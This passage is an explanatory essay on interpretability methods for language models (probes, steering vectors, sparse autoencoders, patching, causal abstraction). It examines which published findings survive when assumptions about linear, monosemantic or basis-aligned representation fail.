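# Which interpretability findings survive when assumptions about representation change

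## What interpretability researchers measure inside a language model

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers design the training procedure, but that procedure sets the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour and produces no explanation of what each one does. Interpretability researchers therefore study the trained model by recording the numbers it computes as it processes text, looking for patterns in them, and changing some of them to see how the output changes. They report findings such as "layer 15 encodes whether a sentence is grammatical" or "feature 2,041 means legal language".

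Claims like these depend on assumptions about how networks store information, most commonly that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this assumption as an approximation that works in some settings and lists a growing number of cases where it fails. To judge how such a failure affects a published finding, a reader needs to know how researchers got the finding.

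### The transformer in outline

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

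Each layer adds something to the vector it receives and passes on the sum:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that the earlier layers have added. There is one such vector for every token position, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Because the total is a sum, researchers can take it apart again and calculate how much each component contributed to the score of a particular next token. (The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers usually fold into the neighbouring weights.)

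Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. If a head puts nearly all its weight on the word "Mary" at the position where the model predicts the next word, it copies something about Mary to that position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each handles a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

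The MLP, or feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a list of numbers, typically four times as long as the vector. It then passes each number through a simple function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and a second matrix brings the list back to the vector's original size. Each number on the longer list is a neuron. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's value, to the residual stream, so a neuron at zero adds nothing.

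An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one point for one input. Examples include the residual stream after layer 15 at the last token of a sentence and the neuron values in the MLP of layer 3.

### Directions in activation space

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and some sentence produced (3, 1, 2). This is a point in three-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. A direction is an arrow of length one, such as (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. This is the activation's projection onto the direction, which measures how far the activation extends along it. Another sentence's activation, (1, 5, −2), has a projection of −1 onto the same direction.

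If French sentences tend to have high projections onto this direction and English sentences tend to have low ones, a researcher might call it the French direction. The researcher can also change an activation by adding a multiple of the direction to it. Adding twice the direction to the second activation gives (2.2, 5, −0.4) and raises its projection from −1 to 1.

The French direction in this example mixes the first and third numbers, so someone who inspected the three numbers one at a time could miss it. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis, such as (0, 1, 0), which picks out the second number. A space with thousands of dimensions contains an enormous number of directions, and much of interpretability work is choosing which ones to examine.

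### The tools

A **linear probe** is a small classifier. Activations with labels go in, and a direction, a threshold and an accuracy come out. The probe computes the projection of an activation *h* onto a learned vector *w*, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability of the property = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 sentences, mostly grammatical, and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling tokens. They ran both versions through several open models, recorded the activation at the last token, and trained a probe on each layer to tell the intact sentences from the damaged ones. Probes on the middle layers generally worked best. The probes also transferred to languages they had not been trained on. For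 the model Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained only on English scored 0.83 on a Swedish test, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the probability the model assigned to each sentence instead gave a score of only 0.66. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about grammaticality, but Barez and colleagues warn that probe accuracy alone cannot show whether later layers use that information.

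A **steering vector** changes the model's behaviour. Two sets of prompts go in, one with a concept and one without, and a vector comes out. The usual recipe is the difference of means, which *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) writes as

*v* = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

If a model's average activation were (2, 1, 3) over requests it refuses and (1, 1, 1) over requests it answers, the steering vector would be the difference, (1, 0, 2). During generation, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at the chosen layer and checks whether the model refuses more often. Subtracting the vector should have the opposite effect. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one method that uses a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token position, and another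 that averages over many pairs and adds it at every position. A change in the output shows that the vector has an influence, but it may work in an unintended way, since adding one vector can affect several properties at once.

Probes and steering vectors both start from a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A **sparse autoencoder**, or SAE, starts from activations alone. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

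activation ≈ constant + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

The *d*'s are the dictionary directions and the *f*'s are their strengths for this input. The SAE's encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results. Training penalises the gap between this sum and the real activation. It also penalises the total of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. Training produces a numbered list of directions without names. A person or an automated pipeline then reads the texts on which an entry is most active and writes a label for it. Researchers often call the entries "features", but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that many prefer "latent" because "feature" already has several other meanings.

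In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096 entries in detail. They labelled entry A/1/3450 "Arabic script". Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this entry is active. That share rises from 25% when the entry is barely active to 98% when its strength is above 5. Removing the entry's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The label is not a perfect fit, though, because the entry stays off at several occurrences of the common Arabic prefix "al-", where a different entry is active.

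**Activation patching** tests which parts of a model matter for a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and measures how far the output scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer shows where the swap has an effect. The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. This pair can locate components that deal with the particular landmark, but a component that only registers that the answer should be a place behaves the same in both runs, so patching it changes nothing.

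**Ablation** is a cruder version of the same idea. The researcher replaces a component's activation with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and observes how the model's behavior changes. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly better founded, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Ablation can mislead when components are redundant. If either of two heads can do the same task, removing one may change very little, even though the model normally relies on it.

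A **circuit diagram** combines the results of many such experiments. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges show which ones feed into others. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The researchers patched one connection at a time, working back from the output, and arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. A second group passes this on to the "name mover" heads, which give less weight to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the model kept 87% of its usual margin between the right name and the wrong one. When they removed all the name movers at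 once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

### Measurement and interpretation

Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. Readers usually see the steps merged, with a measurement and a hypothesis about its meaning stated as a single fact. The table separates the measurement from the hypothesis in a typical claim based on each tool.

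| Tool | Typical sentence | Measurement | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | "Layer 15 encodes X" | A classifier predicts X from layer 15 activations with a certain accuracy | The model represents X there; the classifier is not relying on something that merely goes along with X |
| Steering vector | "This direction controls X" | Adding the vector makes X more frequent in the output | The vector stands for X, and not for a mixture of things that happens to produce X |
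| Sparse autoencoder | "Feature 2,041 means Y" | Entry 2,041 is active mostly on texts about Y | The entry is a real unit of the model, and it has one meaning |
| Patching or ablation | "Component C stores Z" | Overwriting C changes the answer's score on the tested prompts | C holds Z, on other prompts too |
| Circuit diagram | "Head A moves Z to head B" | Patching the connection from A to B lowers the score of the right answer | Z is what travels along the connection, and heads are the right parts to describe |

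The two columns of the Arabic entry differ in how much they assume. The 81% figure is a count, and it doesn't depend on any belief about neural networks. The claim that the model has an Arabic-script feature treats an entry in the SAE's dictionary as a part of the model. Bricken and colleagues found a closely matching entry in a second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, and they take such matches as a sign that features exist beyond a single model. But they leave open whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

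The grammaticality probes raise a similar problem. Wang, Qiu and colleagues found that a probe could still work with only about ten neurons, and that even randomly chosen sets of neurons carried some of the signal. The claim that "the middle layers encode grammaticality" is compatible with both results, but it doesn't specify whether the information is in a few neurons, along one direction, or in some more complicated form. Readers tend to assume whichever view of representation is current, and so do researchers when they choose their next experiment.

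When researchers interpret their measurements, they assume that concepts are directions, that each unit has one meaning, and that they have described the activation along the right axes. If later work shows that one of these assumptions is wrong for the model in question, the recorded accuracies, counts and score changes remain the same. But the published claim went beyond those measurements, so it is unclear how much of it still holds.

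## The three assumptions: linearity, monosemanticity and a chosen basis

Any one of these three assumptions can fail while the other two hold, though papers often treat them as a unit. The Arabic-script entry that Bricken and colleagues found depends on all three.

### Linearity

The idea that concepts are directions goes back to word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands close to "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned the idea into a definition. Each feature *i* has a fixed direction *W*ᵢ, and when several features are present with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the activation is a weighted sum:

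*h* = *c* + *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + *x*₃*W*₃ + …

The constant *c* is the activation when no feature is present. The strengths can depend on the text in any way, because only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear.

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later called this definition confusing. In a 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, he separates the claim that every feature is one-dimensional from the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The second claim has two conditions. "Composition as addition" means that the activation for a text with two features is the sum of what each feature contributes alone. "Intensity as scaling" means that a stronger instance of a feature has a longer arrow in the same direction. If "French" contributes (0.6, 0, 0.8) and "formal" contributes (0, 1, 0), a formal French text has the activation (0.6, 1, 0.8). Doubling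 the strength of "French" in that text gives (1.2, 1, 1.6).

Olah considers these conditions more important than one-dimensionality. Most methods can adapt if some features need two or three dimensions, but if the conditions fail, researchers have to rethink even what a network's weights mean. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes features that may not meet the conditions because they encode a value, such as a cosine, along a direction. Doubling a cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, which is a different value rather than a stronger 0.4, and doubling it again gives 1.6, which is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1.

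Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list several in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, including a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric shells.

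The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because it requires only that some features be directions, and a feature that isn't one doesn't contradict it. Evidence for it also generalizes poorly. Lee and colleagues cite experiments on the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which the relation between a country and its capital was linear, but the relation between a company and its chief executive was not. Results can change with the test data too. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one benchmark but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Even so, most papers that invoke the hypothesis rely on the weak form, and the survey counted 612 papers using the phrase by the end of 2025.

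Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with falsifiable claims. Each claim specifies the model, layer, feature, test data and tolerated error, and whether it concerns formation (the property is linearly readable from the activation) or use (the model relies on the property to produce the output). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) would add to this list the changes of coordinates that leave the claim unchanged.

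### Encoding a feature and reading it

The equation above describes how feature strengths produce an activation. A probe goes the other way and tries to recover a strength from the activation by computing *w* · *h* + *b*. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat these as separate hypotheses, which they call linear representation and linear accessibility. Leaving the constants aside, a probe *w*₁ for feature 1 gives

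*w*₁ · *h* = *x*₁(*w*₁ · *W*₁) + *x*₂(*w*₁ · *W*₂) + *x*₃(*w*₁ · *W*₃) + …

The reading is correct if *w*₁ · *W*₁ is 1 and the other products are close to zero. Those other terms are interference from features the probe isn't meant to measure.

*w*₁ does not have to point the same way as *W*₁. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), and a text contains cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3. The activation is (3.8, 2.4). Projecting it onto the cat direction gives 3.8 instead of 2, because "happy" points partly in that direction. The probe (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to "happy" and gives 3.8 − 1.8 = 2. A researcher should therefore add (1, 0) to increase "cat" but use (1, −0.75) to measure it. An SAE has both kinds of vector, the first in its decoder and the second in its encoder, and Garg and colleagues point out that researchers have been unsure which is the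 feature's "true" direction.

A space can also encode more features than linear probes can read from it. Let *m* be the number of features and *k* the largest number present at once. If any decoding method is allowed, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough. One such method searches for the smallest total of strengths that reproduces the activation exactly, which a single layer cannot do. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that about *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough and that at least about (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) are necessary. For a million features with ten present at a time, and ignoring constant factors, these three expressions come to about 115, 1,380 and 500 respectively. Doubling *k* roughly doubles the first and quadruples the second. Even with linear probes, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

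A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that a property can be read accurately in this sense, because a classifier only needs a threshold that separates texts with the property from texts without it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features that are separable in this way from features whose value a linear function recovers to within a small error on every input. If two features meet the stricter standard, a pair of MLP neurons can read them, and "both present" and "either present" are then readable from the MLP's activations in the same way. Features that are only separable do not combine like this. A property can also be readable without meeting Olah's conditions. For example, a projection recovers the cosine in the earlier example, although scaling the cosine makes no sense.

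### Monosemanticity

A unit is monosemantic if it stands for one concept and polysemantic if it stands for several unrelated ones. The unit can be a neuron, a dictionary entry or any other direction. The best-known polysemantic neuron is in an image model and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Whether a unit passes this test depends on what counts as one concept. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) considers three definitions of a feature, and each gives a different result. If a feature is any function of the input, every neuron is monosemantic, because "whatever activates this neuron" is a function of the input. If a feature is a property that people can understand, the result depends on the reader's vocabulary. "Dog" passes as one concept even though it covers hundreds of breeds, while a property nobody has a word for yet would fail. Elhage and colleagues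 lean towards a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it makes the result for one network depend on another network that may not exist.

In practice, researchers ask whether a unit has a short description. The alternative, as described in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, is that it needs a list of seemingly unrelated concepts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) treat this as a matter of degree in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, distinguishing neurons with one mode, mostly one mode, or several.

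The answer can also depend on whether a researcher examines a unit's inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on mentions of the apostle John, whom tradition credits with one of the Gospels. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output.

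### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. A small example has three features in two dimensions, with arrows of length one spaced 120 degrees apart:

*W*₁ = (1, 0), *W*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *W*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The cosine of the angle between any two of them is −0.5, which is also the projection of one onto the other if the arrows have length one. The table shows the result of reading each feature by projecting the activation onto the feature's direction and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

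| Features present at strength 1 | Activation | Projections onto *W*₁, *W*₂, *W*₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the interference is −0.5 on each of the others, and the ReLU removes it. Two features together come out at half strength, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, only about 1% of the texts with any feature have more than one. If each appears in half of all texts, the share is 57%.

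The 120-degree arrangement depends on the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths and rebuild it, and calculated the loss for each arrangement. Without a ReLU, and with equally important features, the loss is 1 for each dropped feature plus the square of every projection of one feature onto another. The 120-degree arrangement has six such projections, so its loss is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Storing two perpendicular features and dropping the third gives a lower loss of 1. With a ReLU and only one feature present at a time, the 120-degree arrangement has zero loss.

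Their experiments with five features in two dimensions followed this logic. When features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The networks were very small and trained on artificial data, and it is, in the paper's words, "very unclear" what carries over to real ones.

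In the three-feature example, all three features change the first coordinate of the activation, and features 2 and 3 also change the second, so both axes are polysemantic. Some axes must be polysemantic whenever there are more features than axes, but they can be polysemantic even when there aren't. For example, two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular and fit into two dimensions without interference, yet each changes both coordinates. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model, to other causes.

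### A chosen basis

Any complete set of axes can describe an activation, but researchers make the stronger assumption that certain axes match the way the network computes. Elhage and colleagues (2022) call such axes a privileged basis.

In an MLP layer, the activation function makes the neuron axes special because it acts on each neuron's value separately. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). On axes rotated 45 degrees clockwise, the same vector has the coordinates (1.41, 0). The ReLU leaves those unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the axes therefore changes what the network computes. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

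The residual stream has no such function. Components read from it and write to it through matrices, so a researcher can multiply everything written to the stream by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into every matrix that reads from it. All the coordinates change, but each component receives the same numbers and the output stays the same. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested this with random rotations on a model with simplified layer normalisation, and the test loss barely changed.

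Even so, the residual coordinates of trained models aren't all alike. In a 200-million-parameter model, the same researchers found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. Features pointing in random directions would have spread evenly over the coordinates. The researchers ruled out layer normalisation as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding errors, and came to suspect Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each parameter's update separately.

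Later experiments support them. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent (SGD) had no privileged residual basis. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) moved Adam's running averages to a rotated set of axes, which almost eliminated the extreme values. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) found a similar effect inside attention heads by training copies of a transformer that computed the same function at the start but used rotated coordinates inside each head. Gradient descent kept the copies equivalent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine attention differed by 56%. An unusual residual coordinate may therefore result from the training algorithm rather than represent a concept.

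When neither the neurons nor the residual coordinates look suitable, researchers use the directions an SAE has learned instead. This dictionary of directions isn't strictly a basis, because it has more directions than the space has dimensions, so the same activation can be described in many ways. In the 120-degree example, (1, 0) equals *W*₁, but it also equals 1.5*W*₁ + 0.5*W*₂ + 0.5*W*₃. The SAE's penalty on total strength favours the shorter description, so which entries are active depends on the penalty as well as on the network.

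Each of the three assumptions can fail while the other two hold. A neuron that encodes a cosine can have a single meaning and a privileged axis, but it violates linearity because its activation does not scale with the feature's intensity. If two features raise the same two neurons' activations in different proportions, the features can be linear and the neuron axes are privileged, but both neurons are polysemantic. A researcher can also rotate the residual stream until its first coordinate measures exactly "French". That coordinate has one meaning and stores it linearly, but the network's design gives it no special role.

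### What each tool assumes

Lee and colleagues sorted the literature by how papers use the linear representation hypothesis. The largest group uses it to justify linear tools without testing it. These tools depend on different parts of the hypothesis, as the table shows. A circuit diagram depends on the same assumptions as its nodes, which can be attention heads, dictionary entries or neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, proposes using neurons.

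| Tool | Linearity | Monosemanticity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The one property is linearly readable at that layer | Not needed | Not needed; *w* can point anywhere |
| Steering vector | Adding the vector adds the concept | The vector carries one concept | Not needed for a difference of means |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features are linearly encoded and roughly readable | Each dictionary entry has one meaning | The learned dictionary |
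| Neuron label | Not needed for the label | Each neuron has one meaning | The neuron axes |
| Patching or ablating a whole component | Not needed | Needed only to name what the component does | Not needed, beyond the division into components |
| Circuit diagram | Depends on the nodes | Each node has one role | Depends on the nodes |

Suppose a model stores a compass heading as the angle of a vector in a plane, and the vector's length shows how strongly the text refers to that heading. Researchers have reported similar circular arrangements for weekdays and months. East is (1, 0), north is (0, 1) and northeast is (0.71, 0.71). Olah's two conditions hold, but the feature is two-dimensional. A probe that separates north from south still works, but adding the north vector to an activation for east gives (1, 1), which represents northeast more strongly, not north. An SAE might cover the circle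 with eight entries, one for each main compass point. All eight could have accurate labels, even though the model has a single continuous feature and the division into eight comes from the SAE.

The other combination is monosemantic neurons with superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this in typical transformers that are close to full capacity. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 MLP neurons add vectors to a residual stream with 768 dimensions. At most 768 of these vectors can be perpendicular to one another, but every neuron could still have one meaning. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that compression is more necessary in the residual stream. The argument is mostly theoretical, though it also draws on a decomposition method that found fewer active MLP components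 than there are neurons.

If Linsefors is right, researchers can label MLP neurons without a dictionary, but probes and steering vectors in the residual stream still have to deal with overlapping directions. Overlap would also cause errors in circuit diagrams. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfectly interpretable units have to communicate through the narrow residual stream. Two units that are never active on the same text can then have a large weight between them because their directions overlap, and a researcher who reads the circuit from the weights would draw a connection that has no effect.

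## What it means for a finding to survive a change of assumption

When researchers give up an assumption about representation, they may be able to keep a published finding as worded, or they may have to narrow, reinterpret or withdraw it.

### Four outcomes

A finding **stands** if it is true regardless of the assumption. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues removed the name mover heads from GPT-2 small, the margin between the right name and the wrong one fell by only 5%. This result is about attention heads and output scores, not concepts or directions, so it would still be true if GPT-2 stored nothing linearly.

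Researchers **narrow** a finding when it holds for fewer cases than its wording suggests. Theorists have proved that language models represent certain pairs of opposites, such as male and female, as directions. Lee and colleagues point out that these proofs start from the formula

P(next token *y* | text *x*) = softmax(emb(*x*) · unemb(*y*))

Here emb(*x*) is the vector just before the output matrix, unemb(*y*) is that matrix's entry for the token *y*, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The formula describes only the last layer, so the proofs don't support claims about the middle of the network. Yet most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

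A finding is **reinterpreted** when its data stay the same but the explanation changes. In 2019 Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature spreads into a set of dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and explains the same connections as ordinary generalisation and composition.

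A finding counts as **withdrawn** if the evidence no longer supports it, whether or not anyone has retracted it. For example, researchers reported that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, have nearly perpendicular directions under a suitable rescaling of the coordinates, so the geometry seemed to match the meaning. But almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions; with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Later work found the same near-perpendicularity for random concepts, and showed that rescaling can produce it for random vectors. Lee and colleagues describe the original claim as weakened. It could still be true, but near-zero cosines are not evidence for it.

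### Linearity as a premise and as a reason for a method

Lee and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a paper can depend on linearity. Five papers take it as a premise and derive theoretical results from it. If linearity fails for a particular model, layer and feature, those results no longer hold there. Nearly forty papers use linearity only to justify their tools. If it fails, their observations remain true of the models and data they examined, but the reason for choosing the method becomes weaker, because a non-linear method might have found more. In 2021, for example, White and co-authors found that a non-linear probe recovered sentence syntax better than a linear probe with the same number of parameters.

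The distinction works well for clear cases. Garg and colleagues' bound on how many features linear probes can read is a theorem, so it holds however real models work, but it doesn't give the capacity of a model that reads its features non-linearly. A probe's accuracy on a test set, by contrast, is the same number under any theory of representation.

Whole papers are harder to sort this way. The survey lists *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Anthropic researchers used SAEs to find a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, both as evidence for linear representations and as a paper that assumes them. An SAE can only return directions, so finding some is poor evidence that the model uses them. The paper's steering experiment is better evidence because it could have failed, but strengthening the feature did make the model write about the bridge.

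Positive and negative results also depend on linearity in different ways. If a linear probe succeeds on new data, the property is linearly readable there, however the model encodes everything else. If the probe fails, a researcher who concludes that the property is absent is assuming that the model would have encoded it linearly. Linearity is then a premise of the conclusion, even if the paper mentions it only to justify the choice of probe. It is therefore safer to apply the distinction to each claim than to each paper.

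### Testing several assumptions at once

OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. In 2023 Neel Nanda and co-authors trained linear probes on its activations to find out whether they encode the state of the board. As Lee and colleagues recount, probes that labelled pieces "my piece" or "your piece", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99% accuracy in a middle layer, while probes that labelled them black or white were right only 62–75% of the time. The black-or-white result alone might suggest that the model stores the board non-linearly.

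Simple arithmetic shows how the labels can matter so much. Write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. A piece's colour is then the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black:

| Owner | Turn | Colour = owner × turn |
|---|---|---|
| mine (+1) | black (+1) | black (+1) |
| yours (−1) | black (+1) | white (−1) |
| mine (+1) | white (−1) | white (−1) |
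| yours (−1) | white (−1) | black (+1) |

If the model stores owner and turn along two directions, a linear probe can read either of them. It can't read the colour, because no weighted sum of the two numbers gives the sign of their product in more than three of the four rows.

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a scientist never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction takes several hypotheses together. If the prediction fails, at least one of them is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. The black-and-white probes tested linearity together with a choice of labels, layer and games. The researchers kept linearity and changed the labels. They could instead have kept the labels, switched to a non-linear probe, and reported that the model stores colour non-linearly. The mine-and-yours account seems better because the same simple rule then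 covers both players' turns, but the low accuracy of the first probes was not enough to choose between the two accounts.

The philosopher of science William Wimsatt proposed a partial remedy in 1981, which he called robustness. A result is safer if it is reached by several methods that would go wrong for different reasons. Suppose each of two methods gives a certain false result 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both give it only 1% of the time. If all the errors come from one shared assumption, both give it 10% of the time, so the second method adds no evidence.

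Many apparent confirmations in interpretability come from methods that share an assumption. A linear probe, a difference-of-means steering vector and an SAE can all yield the same direction, but all three would miss a concept that isn't represented as a direction. Similarly, Bricken and colleagues found an SAE feature for Arabic script in one transformer and a matching feature in a second. The match makes it unlikely that the feature is an accident of one training run, but both features came from SAEs, so it can't rule out an artifact of the method.

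Patching a whole activation doesn't assume linearity, so it can fail in different ways from a linear probe. Suppose a probe can read a landmark's city from layer 10, and swapping the whole layer 10 activation changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". Then the claim that layer 10 carries information about the city, and that later layers use it, no longer depends on linearity alone. If both experiments used the same prompts, both results still depend on that choice of prompts.

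### Comparing a network with an algorithm

A robust finding relies less on any one assumption. Causal abstraction seems to avoid assumptions about encoding altogether. It compares the network with an explicit algorithm and checks whether changing an intermediate value has the same effect on both.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, apply it to a task with four inputs. The right answer is "true" if *x*₁ = *x*₂ and *x*₃ = *x*₄, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm for the task first computes L (does the left pair match?) and R (does the right pair match?), and then checks whether L and R are the same. An interchange intervention runs this algorithm on one input, the base, but takes the value of L from another input, the source:

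| Run | Inputs | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | a, a, b, c | true | false | false |
| Source | d, e, f, f | false | true | false |
| Base, with L from the source | a, a, b, c | false | false | true |

Both original answers are "false", but the algorithm predicts "true" for the mixed run. To test whether the network does the same, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on the source and record the part of a layer's activation that is supposed to carry L.
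2. Run it on the base up to the same layer, and overwrite that part with the recorded one.
3. Let the network finish, and check whether it answers "true".

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such runs in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. The test is stricter than ordinary activation patching because the algorithm specifies the right output for every swap, while ordinary patching shows only that a swap changes the output.

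In this procedure, an alignment map defines "the part that carries L". The map is a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates and reserves some of them for L, some for R and the rest for neither. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the map rewrites their values as a sum and a difference, with the sum reserved for L. The base activation (3, 1) has sum 4 and difference 2. The source activation (0, 2) has sum 2. Replacing the base's sum with the source's gives sum 2 and difference 2, which converts back to the activation (2, 0). The network then continues from this activation.

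Researchers usually learn the map by keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the map until the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's. They then measure accuracy on held-out examples. The standard method, distributed alignment search, uses a rotation of the axes or something equivalent, so it assumes that the network stores each intermediate value linearly. A simpler map leaves the neurons as they are, which assumes that the neuron axes are the right ones. But the definition of causal abstraction requires neither restriction. If any reversible function may serve as the map, the test apparently no longer depends on how the network encodes information.

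### With no restriction, every algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues prove that this freedom makes the test worthless. If the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable. Texts are, because each one is a finite string of symbols.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never give the same activation. The paper proves that this is almost certain for randomly initialised transformers if their numbers have unlimited precision.
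- Every answer is reachable from every layer. That is, some activation at that layer makes the rest of the network produce it. This can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.
- The network has room for the algorithm: a neuron for each step, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
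- The network gives the right answer for every input.

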